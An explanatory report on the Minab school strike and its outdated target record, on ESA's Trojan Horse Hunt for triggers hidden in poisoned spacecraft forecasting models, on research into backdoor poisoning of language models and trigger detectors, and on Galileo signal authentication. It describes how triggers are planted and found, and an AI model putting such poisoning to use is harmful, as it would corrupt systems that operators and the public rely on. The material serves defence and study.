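The record came from the DIA and nobody had tampered with it, so its only problem was that it was out of date. In PROV's terms, the undivided compound of 2013 and the fenced-off school of 2016 are different entities, and the military label described only the 2013 compound.

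The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 GAO described it as "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years late and the two now run side by side. Under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authority for both targets and no-strike lists, which identify places that forces must not attack. Checking a target against the no-strike list may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because an update that never reached MIDB would be missing from both the target data and the no-strike list.

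The US military had had problems with outdated target data before. In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US forces reportedly relied on an outdated map, according to Just Security. In the mid-2010s, some records for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, and staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. From 2017, the intelligence agencies used new satellite images and other intelligence to update the records of several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the records of critical targets took more than a year. No comparable effort seems to have covered all the Iranian records before February 2026.

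### What the Maven Smart System did

Maven Smart System is software from the company Palantir that the US military uses to plan and run operations, from targeting to command and control. It combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Bloomberg's officials described the Minab site's route through it:

1. Staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, still labelled as an IRGC facility.
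2. The site emerged as one of the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.
3. The target then went through the later stages of review. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part in this process.

No report shows that Maven or any other software chose the school by itself, a point The New Indian Express also makes in its review of the coverage. According to Just Security, officials thought the error was unlikely to have begun in an AI-assisted mapping system. The wrong label was years older than the use of Maven in this war.

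Maven may still have made the label more convincing. Just Security's analysis suggests that such a system could have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. This is plausible because a label from 2013 can look as current as last week's radar data when both appear in the same display. Investigators found that confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next, according to The New Indian Express, but reviewers working from a paper list might have been just as confident. To determine whether Maven made a difference, investigators would need to trace the recommendation back to its inputs and recover what each reviewer saw.

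The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

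Palantir's argument is strong on the label, which came from the DIA, but weaker on what users could reasonably expect. People who see 150 sources merged into one picture may well assume that the sources have been checked against each other. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could therefore build such a check, but it would have helped at Minab only if Maven had access to the analyst's remark or a recent image, and it is not known whether it had either.

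Responsibility within the government is also divided. The DIA maintains the database, CENTCOM turned its data into coordinates, and Pentagon doctrine makes the commander responsible for the decision to strike. When CNN asked the DIA about the outdated information, a spokesperson deferred to the Pentagon, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Even if a contract assigns responsibility for data quality, the people at a targeting desk may not know its terms. A line on their display reading "Maven has not checked the age of this record" would have corrected the misunderstanding where it could do harm.

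### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. According to The New Indian Express, planners had only days before the strikes to assess and approve a similar number of potential targets. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that this time pressure, the gaps in the data, staff cuts and overreliance on AI helped create the conditions for the error.

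Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN's sources said analysts first updated mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat. Prioritising them was reasonable, since a missile launcher can move overnight and can shoot back. But it left many fixed sites with old records, and some still went onto the strike list.

Fixed sites are also the easiest to check. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent image of a building with its label, a thousand sites would take 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for ten analysts. The half hour is a guess, and the North Korean effort shows that a full update takes far longer, but an analyst would not have needed a full update to notice a soccer pitch.

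CENTCOM's civilian harm mitigation team, whose work includes mapping where civilians live and gather, might also have caught the error. It had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such units across the Pentagon. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that CENTCOM later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's account leaves open whether it would have raised doubts. It would probably have had a good chance, because the school had its own website. Stewart and Ali found archived copies of that website, as they report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

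US doctrine also offers commanders an optional process called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". CENTCOM vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered the fuller process, which brings in other intelligence agencies, according to Point.md's *Разведка США допустила просчеты, приведшие к атаке на школу в Иране*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's report.

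### The bypassed warnings

In July CNN reported that the military's systems had flagged the data as old. Its three sources said the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to the Bulgarian article, the alerts required a senior officer's approval before a site could join the strike list. If so, the software stopped the process until someone with authority acted, rather than only displaying a notice.

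It is less clear what the warnings covered. Straight Arrow News describes warnings that intelligence about the Minab site itself was years out of date. The Xinhua summary describes a broader notice, in both MIDB and MARS, that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. A commander would have learned little about any single building from such a general notice.

CNN's account also does not fit easily with Bloomberg's. If the targeting platform was already displaying warnings about old data, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to find it. Perhaps the officers who dismissed the warnings were not the ones who later used Maven, and the warnings were not passed on with the records. That would explain how later reviewers could be so confident in the label, but nobody has confirmed it.

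### The Pentagon investigation and the UN findings

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the usual third stage, DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, according to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), which carried CNN's reporting. A US official said that a separate investigation, led from outside CENTCOM and independent of the agencies involved in the strike, was meant to replace it. Using an independent investigation has some merit, since the DIA would have been reviewing its own label.

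CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered that investigation in March and chose an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general's findings went to CENTCOM in April. They were still unpublished in late September, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. One of CNN's sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Officers choosing further targets in Iran therefore could not learn from it. President Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

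On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran announced that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the US had acted recklessly because it knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked without adequate verification. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report.

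The mission's account of the intelligence differs from the press reports in one respect. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the same report also cites civil society groups who thought outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation. Both could be true if planners believed a commander was at the "base" and took its boundaries from an old record. For now, the outdated record has more support as an explanation, because the satellite images fit it and Bloomberg and CNN each heard about it from officials. A provenance record would help decide between the two explanations by showing which reports the target was derived from.

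The finding of recklessness depends on what people knew. A Just Security article, written when only the preliminary US findings were public, doubted that a war crimes charge could succeed, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It added that evidence of specific warnings to commanders could change the analysis of command responsibility. A log of which warnings appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed them would therefore be as important to the officers' defence as to the case against them.

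### Which fields would have exposed the error

The Minab record is secret. The table below shows what a few provenance fields might have contained, assuming the press accounts are right.

| Field | Likely content for Minab |
|---|---|
| Current label | IRGC naval facility |
| Source of the label | DIA, from the period when base and school shared a compound |
| Date someone last verified the building's use | 2016 or earlier |
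| Date of the newest image examined | About 2019 |
| Conflicting reports | Analyst's remark of 2019 on changes at the site, unresolved |

The verification date should change only when a named person records what the building is used for and the evidence for that use. Confirming that a building still stands at the stated coordinates doesn't show how it is used. Staff looked at the building several times after 2019, and if each look had reset a "last reviewed" field, the record would have seemed up to date.

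The field for conflicting reports depends on a link between the databases. Every target in the DIA's database has an entry in the military's "basic encyclopedia". If the analyst's tool had attached the 2019 remark to that entry, the targeting database could have shown the remark automatically. The entry would also need to treat each building separately, because "changes at the site" could otherwise refer to a new pier at the naval base.

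The fields would have prevented nothing without a rule that acts on them. A simple one would admit a fixed site to the strike list only if both of these conditions hold:

- today's date − date of last verified use ≤ 90 days
- number of unresolved conflicting reports = 0

The 90-day figure is only an example. The Minab record would have failed the first condition by more than nine years and the second because of the 2019 remark. To clear the record, an analyst would have had to examine a recent image, and the one from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the yard.

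### Would another warning have helped?

If CNN's sources are right, commanders overrode a warning they already had, so better records might only have given them another one to override. The Army's 1991 message about the Patriot's "very long run times" had a similar weakness, because it too was a true warning that left the people in charge free to carry on.

But the two fields would have produced different kinds of warning. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 600 are old and 20 of those also carry an unresolved report of a change. The age warning would appear 600 times, and a commander under orders to attack within days would be tempted to dismiss them all. The conflict warning would appear 20 times, each time with a specific reason, and analysts could examine all 20 in a day. At Minab, commanders received the general warning but, as far as anyone has reported, not the specific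 one. The objection is therefore much stronger against adding age warnings than against connecting the databases.

A rule that blocks strikes on unverified targets is harder to ignore than a notice, but a launcher preparing to fire may be gone before anyone can verify it, so commanders need a way to override the rule. A strike on a building can usually wait a day, although planners who want to paralyse an enemy at the outset will dispute this. The override could apply to one target at a time, require a written reason and a second officer's approval, and stay attached to the record so that every later reviewer sees it. Then nobody could clear hundreds of old records with one decision, and the lawyer doing the final review would know that the label was unverified.

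A determined commander could still go ahead despite all of this. Commanders could also ask to raise the limit from 90 days to ten years, so only someone outside the command that has to deliver the targets should have the authority to change it.

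## Hidden triggers in spacecraft forecasting models

Someone who poisons a machine-learning model's training data can hide a trigger in the model, an input pattern that makes it give an output the attacker chose. Unlike the outdated label at Minab, a trigger is not stored as a database entry that an analyst could read and correct. In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) invited outsiders to find triggers in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry.

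### Why operators forecast telemetry and keep retraining

Spacecraft controllers have long set fixed limits on selected measurements, such as a battery's temperature, and watched for values outside them, but this alerts them only once something has gone wrong. A forecasting model predicts the next hours or days from recent telemetry, so controllers can see when a value is approaching its limit. Operators also use forecasts to budget power, avoid collisions and plan missions. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) links this work to the rapid growth in the number of spacecraft, which makes automation more attractive.

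A forecasting model goes out of date as the space environment changes and the mission enters new phases. Operators therefore retrain it or fine-tune it (continue training the existing model on newer data). Each update is another opportunity to poison the model. A fine-tuned version also starts from the previous version's weights, so it may inherit a trigger from an update made years earlier.

### How false telemetry could reach a model

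The route from spacecraft to model has many stages. Roberts, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space*, describe it for an ESA system that looks for signs of cyberattack in mission data:

1. The spacecraft sends telemetry by radio to a ground station.
2. The ground station forwards it to the mission control centre over a dedicated link, or as files over the internet.
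3. The control centre processes the telemetry, and a separate system distributes it to other users.
4. ESA's platform for building AI applications collects live or archived data and stores the parts that are useful for training.
5. Training software produces a new model and places it in a store, from which the operational system loads it.

An attacker could imitate the spacecraft's signal, alter data between two stages, or change files on a server. The system also lets users mark an alert as true or false and uses their answers in retraining, so a stolen account might be enough to mislead it. Roberts and colleagues add that engineers traditionally protected civil missions against accidental faults and neglected deliberate attacks.

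An intruder at the last stage could alter the model file directly, in which case the training data would be perfectly clean.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

ESA ran the Trojan Horse Hunt on Kaggle, a data science competition website, from 29 May to 29 August 2025. The first prize was $600, and 217 teams submitted solutions.

The organisers took three channels of real telemetry covering 14 years of one ESA mission and averaged the readings over ten-minute intervals, which left 736,417 time points. Their forecasting model was an N-HiTS, a neural network whose blocks specialise in slower or faster variations in a signal. It had about 12.7 million parameters, read 400 points (just under three days) and forecast the next 400. ESA's operations centre was already using this type of model in development and was considering it for operations.

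The organisers planted the triggers as follows:

1. They trained one clean model on the whole dataset.
2. They designed a trigger 75 points long, or twelve and a half hours, across the three channels.
3. They added copies of it to a stretch of telemetry at regular intervals of 400 points. The stretch used for fine-tuning made up one thirtieth of the dataset, so it held roughly 60 copies.
4. They fine-tuned the clean model on that stretch and on an equally long clean one, generally stopping once the model reacted to the trigger.

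They produced 45 test models, 44 of them poisoned in this way, each with its own trigger. Some triggers were simple, such as an upside-down sine wave or a constant shift, and one was a random oscillation. Model 37 had no trigger, to test whether the teams' methods would falsely detect one.

If *X* is a piece of recent telemetry, *T* the trigger, *f* the clean model and *g* the poisoned one, the models behaved like this:

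- *g(X)* ≈ *f(X)*
- *g(X + T)* ≈ *f(X)* + *T*

In the first line, the trigger is absent and the two models give almost the same forecast, which is why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem. In the second line, the trigger appears in the input and the poisoned model adds a copy of it to the forecast.

Kotowski and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew what a certain manoeuvre looks like in telemetry could make a model predict it again and again. In the worst case, they write, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, an emergency state in which it suspends normal work. But this would require controllers or automatic software to act on the forecasts. False forecasts that confuse the controllers seem more likely.

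### The scores

For each model, a team submitted its reconstruction of the trigger, which consisted of 75 × 3 = 225 values. The organisers scored it with this formula:

error = (1/225) × Σ min(|*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*| / *R*, 1)

Here *yᵢ* is a true value, *ŷᵢ* is the team's value, and *R* is the range of the true trigger's values, counting zero as one of them. Trigger 12, for example, was −0.05 throughout, so *R* was 0.05, and a guess of −0.04 throughout would have an error of 0.2. The cap of 1 kept a single wild value from ruining a score. The final ranking used the average error over 30 of the models, and a public leaderboard during the competition used the other 15.

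| Submission | Average error |
|---|---|
| Zeros for every trigger | 0.17306 |
| Organisers' baseline method | 0.15039 |
| Popular method that one participant shared | 0.09815 |
| Second place (team ESA Sports) | 0.05131 |
| First place (team AmbrosM) | 0.04428 |

Submitting all zeros gave a deceptively good score. In 17 of the 30 models the trigger affected only one channel, so at least 150 of the 225 true values in each were zero. The baseline therefore scored only slightly better than all zeros. Half the teams beat the all-zero score and about a third beat the baseline, many by reusing the shared method.

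The difference in quality is larger than the gap between 0.10 and 0.05 suggests. The shared method missed four triggers and got the shape of eight others badly wrong, whereas AmbrosM's reconstructions were close to the originals, with small errors mostly at the edges.

### How the best methods worked

The baseline adapted Neural Cleanse, a method for finding triggers in image classifiers. It adjusted a candidate pattern until adding the pattern to the input produced a very different forecast that followed the shape of the altered input.

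AmbrosM, the entry of Ambros Marzetta of the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, made fuller use of the copying. For a candidate pattern *d*, let *G(d)* = *g(X + d)* − *g(X)*, the change in the forecast when *d* is added to the input. For the true trigger, *G(T)* ≈ *T*. The method searched for a pattern with that property:

1. It tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, in different channels and at five positions in the input, and kept the best.
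2. It made small changes to the winner, for instance shifting, squeezing or smoothing it, and kept those that helped.
3. It refined all the values with gradient descent, a procedure that calculates which small adjustments would improve the result most.
4. It replaced *d* with *G(d)*, repeatedly. If *d* is already near the trigger, each replacement can bring it nearer.
5. It set any channel with only tiny values to zero.

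The first three steps needed a measure of quality. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it was

quality = ‖*G(d)*‖ / ‖*G(d)* − *d*‖^1.3

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a pattern. The denominator is small when the forecast reproduces the candidate well. On its own it would favour an empty pattern, which any model reproduces perfectly, so the numerator also requires a strong effect.

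ESA Sports used an evolutionary search that combined and mutated 100 initial candidates over 50 generations, refining the best fifth each time with gradient descent. A final smoothing step then distorted its reconstruction of the random-oscillation trigger. AmbrosM and the third-placed team, Shotte, reconstructed that trigger well, so their success did not depend entirely on the organisers choosing regular shapes.

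ESA Sports' method took about an hour for all 45 models, and AmbrosM's took 13 hours, or about 17 minutes per model. An operator could have time to run either method on every update. Even trying 20 possible trigger lengths with AmbrosM's method would take less than six hours per model.

### What the teams knew that an operator would not

The organisers withheld the shapes of the triggers, the delay before the model responded and the details of the poisoning, but the teams' task was otherwise much easier than a real operator's would be.

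| Teams in the competition | A real operator |
|---|---|
| Expected one trigger in each model | Does not know whether there are any, or how many |
| Knew that it lasted 75 points | Does not know its length |
| Knew that the forecast would copy it | Does not know what it does |
| Had clean data and a clean version of the model | May have neither, if a contractor trained the model |
| Could test up to three submissions a day against the public leaderboard | Gets no feedback |

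The model's copying of the trigger into its forecast matters most. If a trigger instead made the model forecast a normal temperature while a battery was overheating, the change in the forecast would look nothing like the trigger. Step 4 would then lead away from the trigger, and the quality measure would reward the wrong patterns. Hiding a fault also seems more useful to an attacker than repeating a sine wave. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and that the winning methods would not scale well to unknown lengths, varying delays and more complex responses.

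The competition also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 45 models was clean. The top three teams handled it correctly, but ESA Sports did so by entering zeros by hand when its search did not converge. An operator who checks hundreds of clean updates needs a method that reliably reports no trigger when there is none.

Even a correctly reconstructed pattern may be harmless. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński et al., 2025), the competition's announcement, points out that a model may have learned a new sequence of commands and the spacecraft's normal reaction to it. From the outside, this looks much like a trigger. Entrants therefore had to submit the pattern itself, not just report whether there was one, so that an engineer who knows the spacecraft could judge it.

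### Newer detectors

Researchers who study language models have since tried to find triggers with less help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The results are good, but the clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Microsoft's scanner also offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

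Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger by examining a model's weights, without running the model. This worked for all 14 ordinary triggers in two small language models. When Khilar trained models to defeat the method, the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall, although traces remained. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 poisoned language models for testing detectors under conditions closer to an operator's, with no training data, no trusted reference model and no certainty that a model is poisoned.

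Detection tools are clearly improving, and operators would benefit from running them before accepting an update. A positive result is a good reason to investigate, but the tools can't yet show that a model has no hidden trigger.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Experiments on language models suggest that 14 years of good telemetry might not protect a forecasting model from a few false readings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes work by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per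 parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each consisted of a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the poisoning worked, the model would write nonsense after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

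With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion tokens = 0.0035 per cent of the training text
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion tokens = 0.00016 per cent

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

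A fine-tuning experiment is closer to the operator's situation. Researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples to make it comply whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that switched the model from English to German. The team didn't test whether its triggers would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that, in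 models of up to 4 billion parameters, a trigger planted in the initial training data can survive clean later training.

The figure of 250 also does not carry over to telemetry. The organisers of the Trojan Horse Hunt used only about 60 copies of a trigger, in a much smaller model of a different kind, and did not report the smallest number that would have worked. A percentage is probably a poor measure of safety for telemetry too. An operator who tolerates errors in 0.1 per cent of 736,417 time points would accept 736 false ones, enough for nine complete triggers.

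Anthropic argues that getting any chosen material into the training data is harder for an attacker than supplying enough examples, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Similarly, an intruder with access to a telemetry archive could probably alter 60 stretches as easily as one, so controlling access is more useful than diluting false data.

### Which attack a published hash stops

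*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated two ways of getting false material into large public datasets, and a published hash stops only one of them. The paper's term for the first is split-view poisoning. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. When the owner of an address let it expire, anyone could buy it and put up a different picture. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

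A hash prevents this if the dataset's maintainer publishes one for each original picture and users discard any download that does not match. Six datasets adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Two older datasets already had them, but most of the common download programs did not check them.

In frontrunning, the second attack, an attacker inserts false material before anyone calculates a hash. Wikipedia published copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could insert false text just before the copying software reached an article. Editors might remove the text within minutes, but the published copy would keep it, and the copy's hash would still match. The researchers proposed delaying release, for instance by holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections.

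Strict hashing can also exclude usable data. Five years after one dataset was released, 2.9 million of its pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Harmless changes such as resizing alter a hash just as completely as an attack does, so a user who accepted only exact matches would have had to discard 62 per cent of the available pictures.

Both attacks have counterparts in telemetry. Hashes made at the ground station would expose later changes to the archive, but not false telemetry that arrived over the radio link. Waiting before training on new telemetry gives engineers time to notice a problem, but the model then learns from older data, which partly defeats the purpose of retraining.

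Harmless changes are easier to deal with here because the operator controls the processing. If the operator averages readings over ten minutes, as ESA's organisers did, the new file's hash will not match that of the raw telemetry. The operator can keep both hashes and the averaging program, and an auditor can rerun the program on the raw file to check whether it produces the training file.

### What training records can and cannot do

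Nobody can yet inspect a finished model reliably, so the records of how it was made matter more. For each update, an operator would want to record the previous model version, the hashes of the raw files, and the telemetry period, programs and settings used.

Such records would make the detectors more useful. If a search turns up a suspicious pattern in a new model, engineers could look for it in the telemetry used for that update and compare the times with the log of commands sent to the spacecraft. If the pattern always follows the same command, it is probably a normal reaction. If it appears in the training file but not in the raw files from the ground station, someone or something changed the data in between.

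Provenance records would also help with repair. An operator who finds false telemetry from March can identify every model version descended from the March update, go back to the version before it, and repeat the later updates without the bad data. This is safer than relying on further clean training to remove the trigger, because that method worked so slowly in the language-model experiment. Retraining from the recorded data would also remove a trigger that someone had put directly into the model file, which no record of the data could reveal. Retraining is a modest job for a forecasting model with 12.7 million parameters, but it could be prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

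None of this helps if the source data was false from the start, because retraining on it would plant the same trigger. To catch this, engineers need evidence that the attacker doesn't control. The current from a solar panel, for example, should drop when the spacecraft enters the Earth's shadow, and anyone who knows the orbit can calculate when that happens. Checking for this drop would expose a crude forgery, but a careful attacker could add a small pattern to genuine readings without changing the drop.

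## Signing navigation signals and satellite images at the source

Hashes recorded at a ground station protect telemetry only once it has arrived. To protect data from the moment it leaves a spacecraft, the sender has to authenticate it. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites now do this for civilian users through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which the EU declared operational on 24 July 2025. Satellite imagery seems to be further behind, although suitable methods exist.

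### What a navigation satellite broadcasts

A navigation satellite broadcasts a message giving its orbit and clock error, along with a repeating code. A receiver measures how late the code arrives to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can work out its position and correct its own clock.

The message and code formats of civilian navigation signals are public, so anyone with the right equipment can imitate the signals, a practice called spoofing. The European Commission (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including civil aircraft, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, especially around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. A sensor that takes its time or position from a spoofed receiver passes the error on to every track built from its reports.

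OSNMA authenticates the message but not the arrival time of the code.

### Why the satellites release their keys late

Galileo has little room for an ordinary digital signature on every message, although that would be simpler. OSNMA gets 40 bits every two seconds, or 600 bits every 30 seconds, and a signature of the shorter type Galileo supports takes up 512 bits.

A message authentication code, or tag, is much shorter than a digital signature. The sender computes it from the data and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. But every receiver then needs the key, and anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge messages for all the others.

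Galileo avoids this with a method called TESLA, in which the satellites send the tag first and release the key afterwards. By the time a forger has the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Signal-in-Space Interface Control Document* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. The operator picks a random secret key, hashes it to get a second key, hashes that to get a third, and so on. Each hash also includes the time and a fixed random pattern.
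2. The last key in this chain is the root. The operator signs it with an ordinary digital signature, and the satellites broadcast the root and its signature.
3. The satellites use the keys in reverse order, starting with the one next to the root. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash, so a published key doesn't help a forger find the next one.
4. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, followed in the next half-minute by a tag made with a key that is still secret.
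5. The satellite releases that key 30 seconds after the tag. The receiver hashes the key, checks that the result matches the previous key, then recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it stored.

### An example with three keys

This example replaces the real hash with a toy calculation that squares the key, divides the result by 9,797 and keeps the remainder. The operator starts from the secret key *K₃* = 1234.

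- *K₂* = remainder of 1234² ÷ 9,797 = 4221
- *K₁* = remainder of 4221² ÷ 9,797 = 5895
- *K₀* = remainder of 5895² ÷ 9,797 = 1066, the root, which the operator signs

Suppose that the navigation data is the number 57, and that a tag is the last three digits of data × key.

| Half-minute | The satellite broadcasts | The receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data 57 and key *K₁* = 5895 | Gets 1066 from 5895, which matches the signed root, and accepts *K₁* |
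| 2 | Tag 338, made with *K₃*, and key *K₂* = 4221 | Gets 5895 from 4221, accepts *K₂* and stores the tag |
| 3 | Key *K₃* = 1234 | Gets 4221 from 1234, accepts *K₃*, calculates 57 × 1234 = 70,338 and accepts the data |

If a forger had changed the data to 58, the receiver would have calculated 58 × 1234 = 71,572, and 572 does not match the tag. The forger could not have replaced the tag with 572 in the second half-minute, because *K₃* was still secret.

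A laptop could break this toy version immediately by trying every key. Galileo's keys are 128 bits long, according to *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024), which makes such a search infeasible.

The chain also works when reception has gaps. If noise wipes out *K₂*, the receiver can apply the calculation to *K₃* twice and compare the result with *K₁*.

### The chance of guessing a tag

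A forger could also try to guess the tag without the key. *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023) points out that this might work if the tags were too short. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets the minimum at 40 bits, so a blind guess has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The forger can't test guesses in private until the key is public, and so has to broadcast each one. At one guess every 30 seconds, success would take about a million years on average.

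Stealing the chain's starting key would be far more useful to an attacker. All the satellites share one chain, which lets one satellite authenticate another's data but would also let a thief make valid tags for the whole constellation. The operator can revoke a stolen chain, but the satellites would then broadcast a "Don't Use" status for at least two hours, during which users would have no authentication.

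### The receiver's clock

The method fails if a receiver accepts a tag after the key is public. If its clock runs a minute slow, a forger can wait for the key, make a matching tag for false data, and broadcast everything late but in the correct order. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver's time to be accurate to within 15 seconds. Receivers with poorer clocks can use special tags whose keys come five minutes later.

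The receiver needs an independent source for this time, such as its own battery-powered clock or a secure network connection. It cannot safely rely on the time it calculates from Galileo, because OSNMA does not authenticate that calculation.

Once a TESLA key is public, anyone can use it to make a tag for false data, whereas a digital signature can still serve as evidence years later. An investigator who finds data, tag and key in a receiver's memory therefore can't tell from these alone whether they came from a satellite or from someone who edited the memory afterwards. The log also needs trustworthy evidence that the tag arrived before the key was released, or an independent recording of the same broadcast for comparison.

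### Replayed signals

An attacker can record genuine Galileo signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The message is unchanged, so its tags are still valid, but the code arrives late and the receiver calculates the wrong distance. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so even tiny delays cause significant errors, and the 15-second clock check will not detect them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that many recent attacks on OSNMA exploit this weakness.

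In its receiver guidelines, the EU warns that users cannot consider a position authenticated if it rests on unverified distances. In the European Commission presentation *Galileo OSNMA*, Fernandez-Hernandez (2025) makes the same point but argues that combining OSNMA with other checks makes spoofing very complicated. Nobody can predict the tags, so an attacker cannot prepare the whole signal in advance. A receiver can also look for unusual signal strength or sudden jumps in position, and compare its movement with readings from motion sensors. Several antennas can reveal that signals supposedly from different satellites all come from one direction.

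OSNMA has been adopted despite these limits. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. A tachograph records a driver's hours and journeys, so a delay of a minute or two in authenticating its data does little harm. A missile defence radar could not wait that long for each new piece of data. The EU does not intend OSNMA for such uses. Its service definition excludes safety-critical purposes unless certified systems supplement OSNMA, and directs defence users to Galileo's restricted Public Regulated Service, which authenticates both the message and the distance measurement in real time.

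For civilian users, the EU is testing a Signal Authentication Service that also covers distance measurements. The satellites encrypt the code on another frequency. A receiver downloads an encrypted copy of the expected code in advance, then records a short sample of the signal on that frequency. It can decrypt the copy only when the satellites release the relevant OSNMA key, and it then checks whether the sample contains that code. On Fernandez-Hernandez's timeline, the first operational service comes after 2027.

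This will make it much harder to forge a signal with a chosen delay. But someone who relays the entire encrypted signal will also relay the genuine code, so receivers will still need good clocks and consistency checks.

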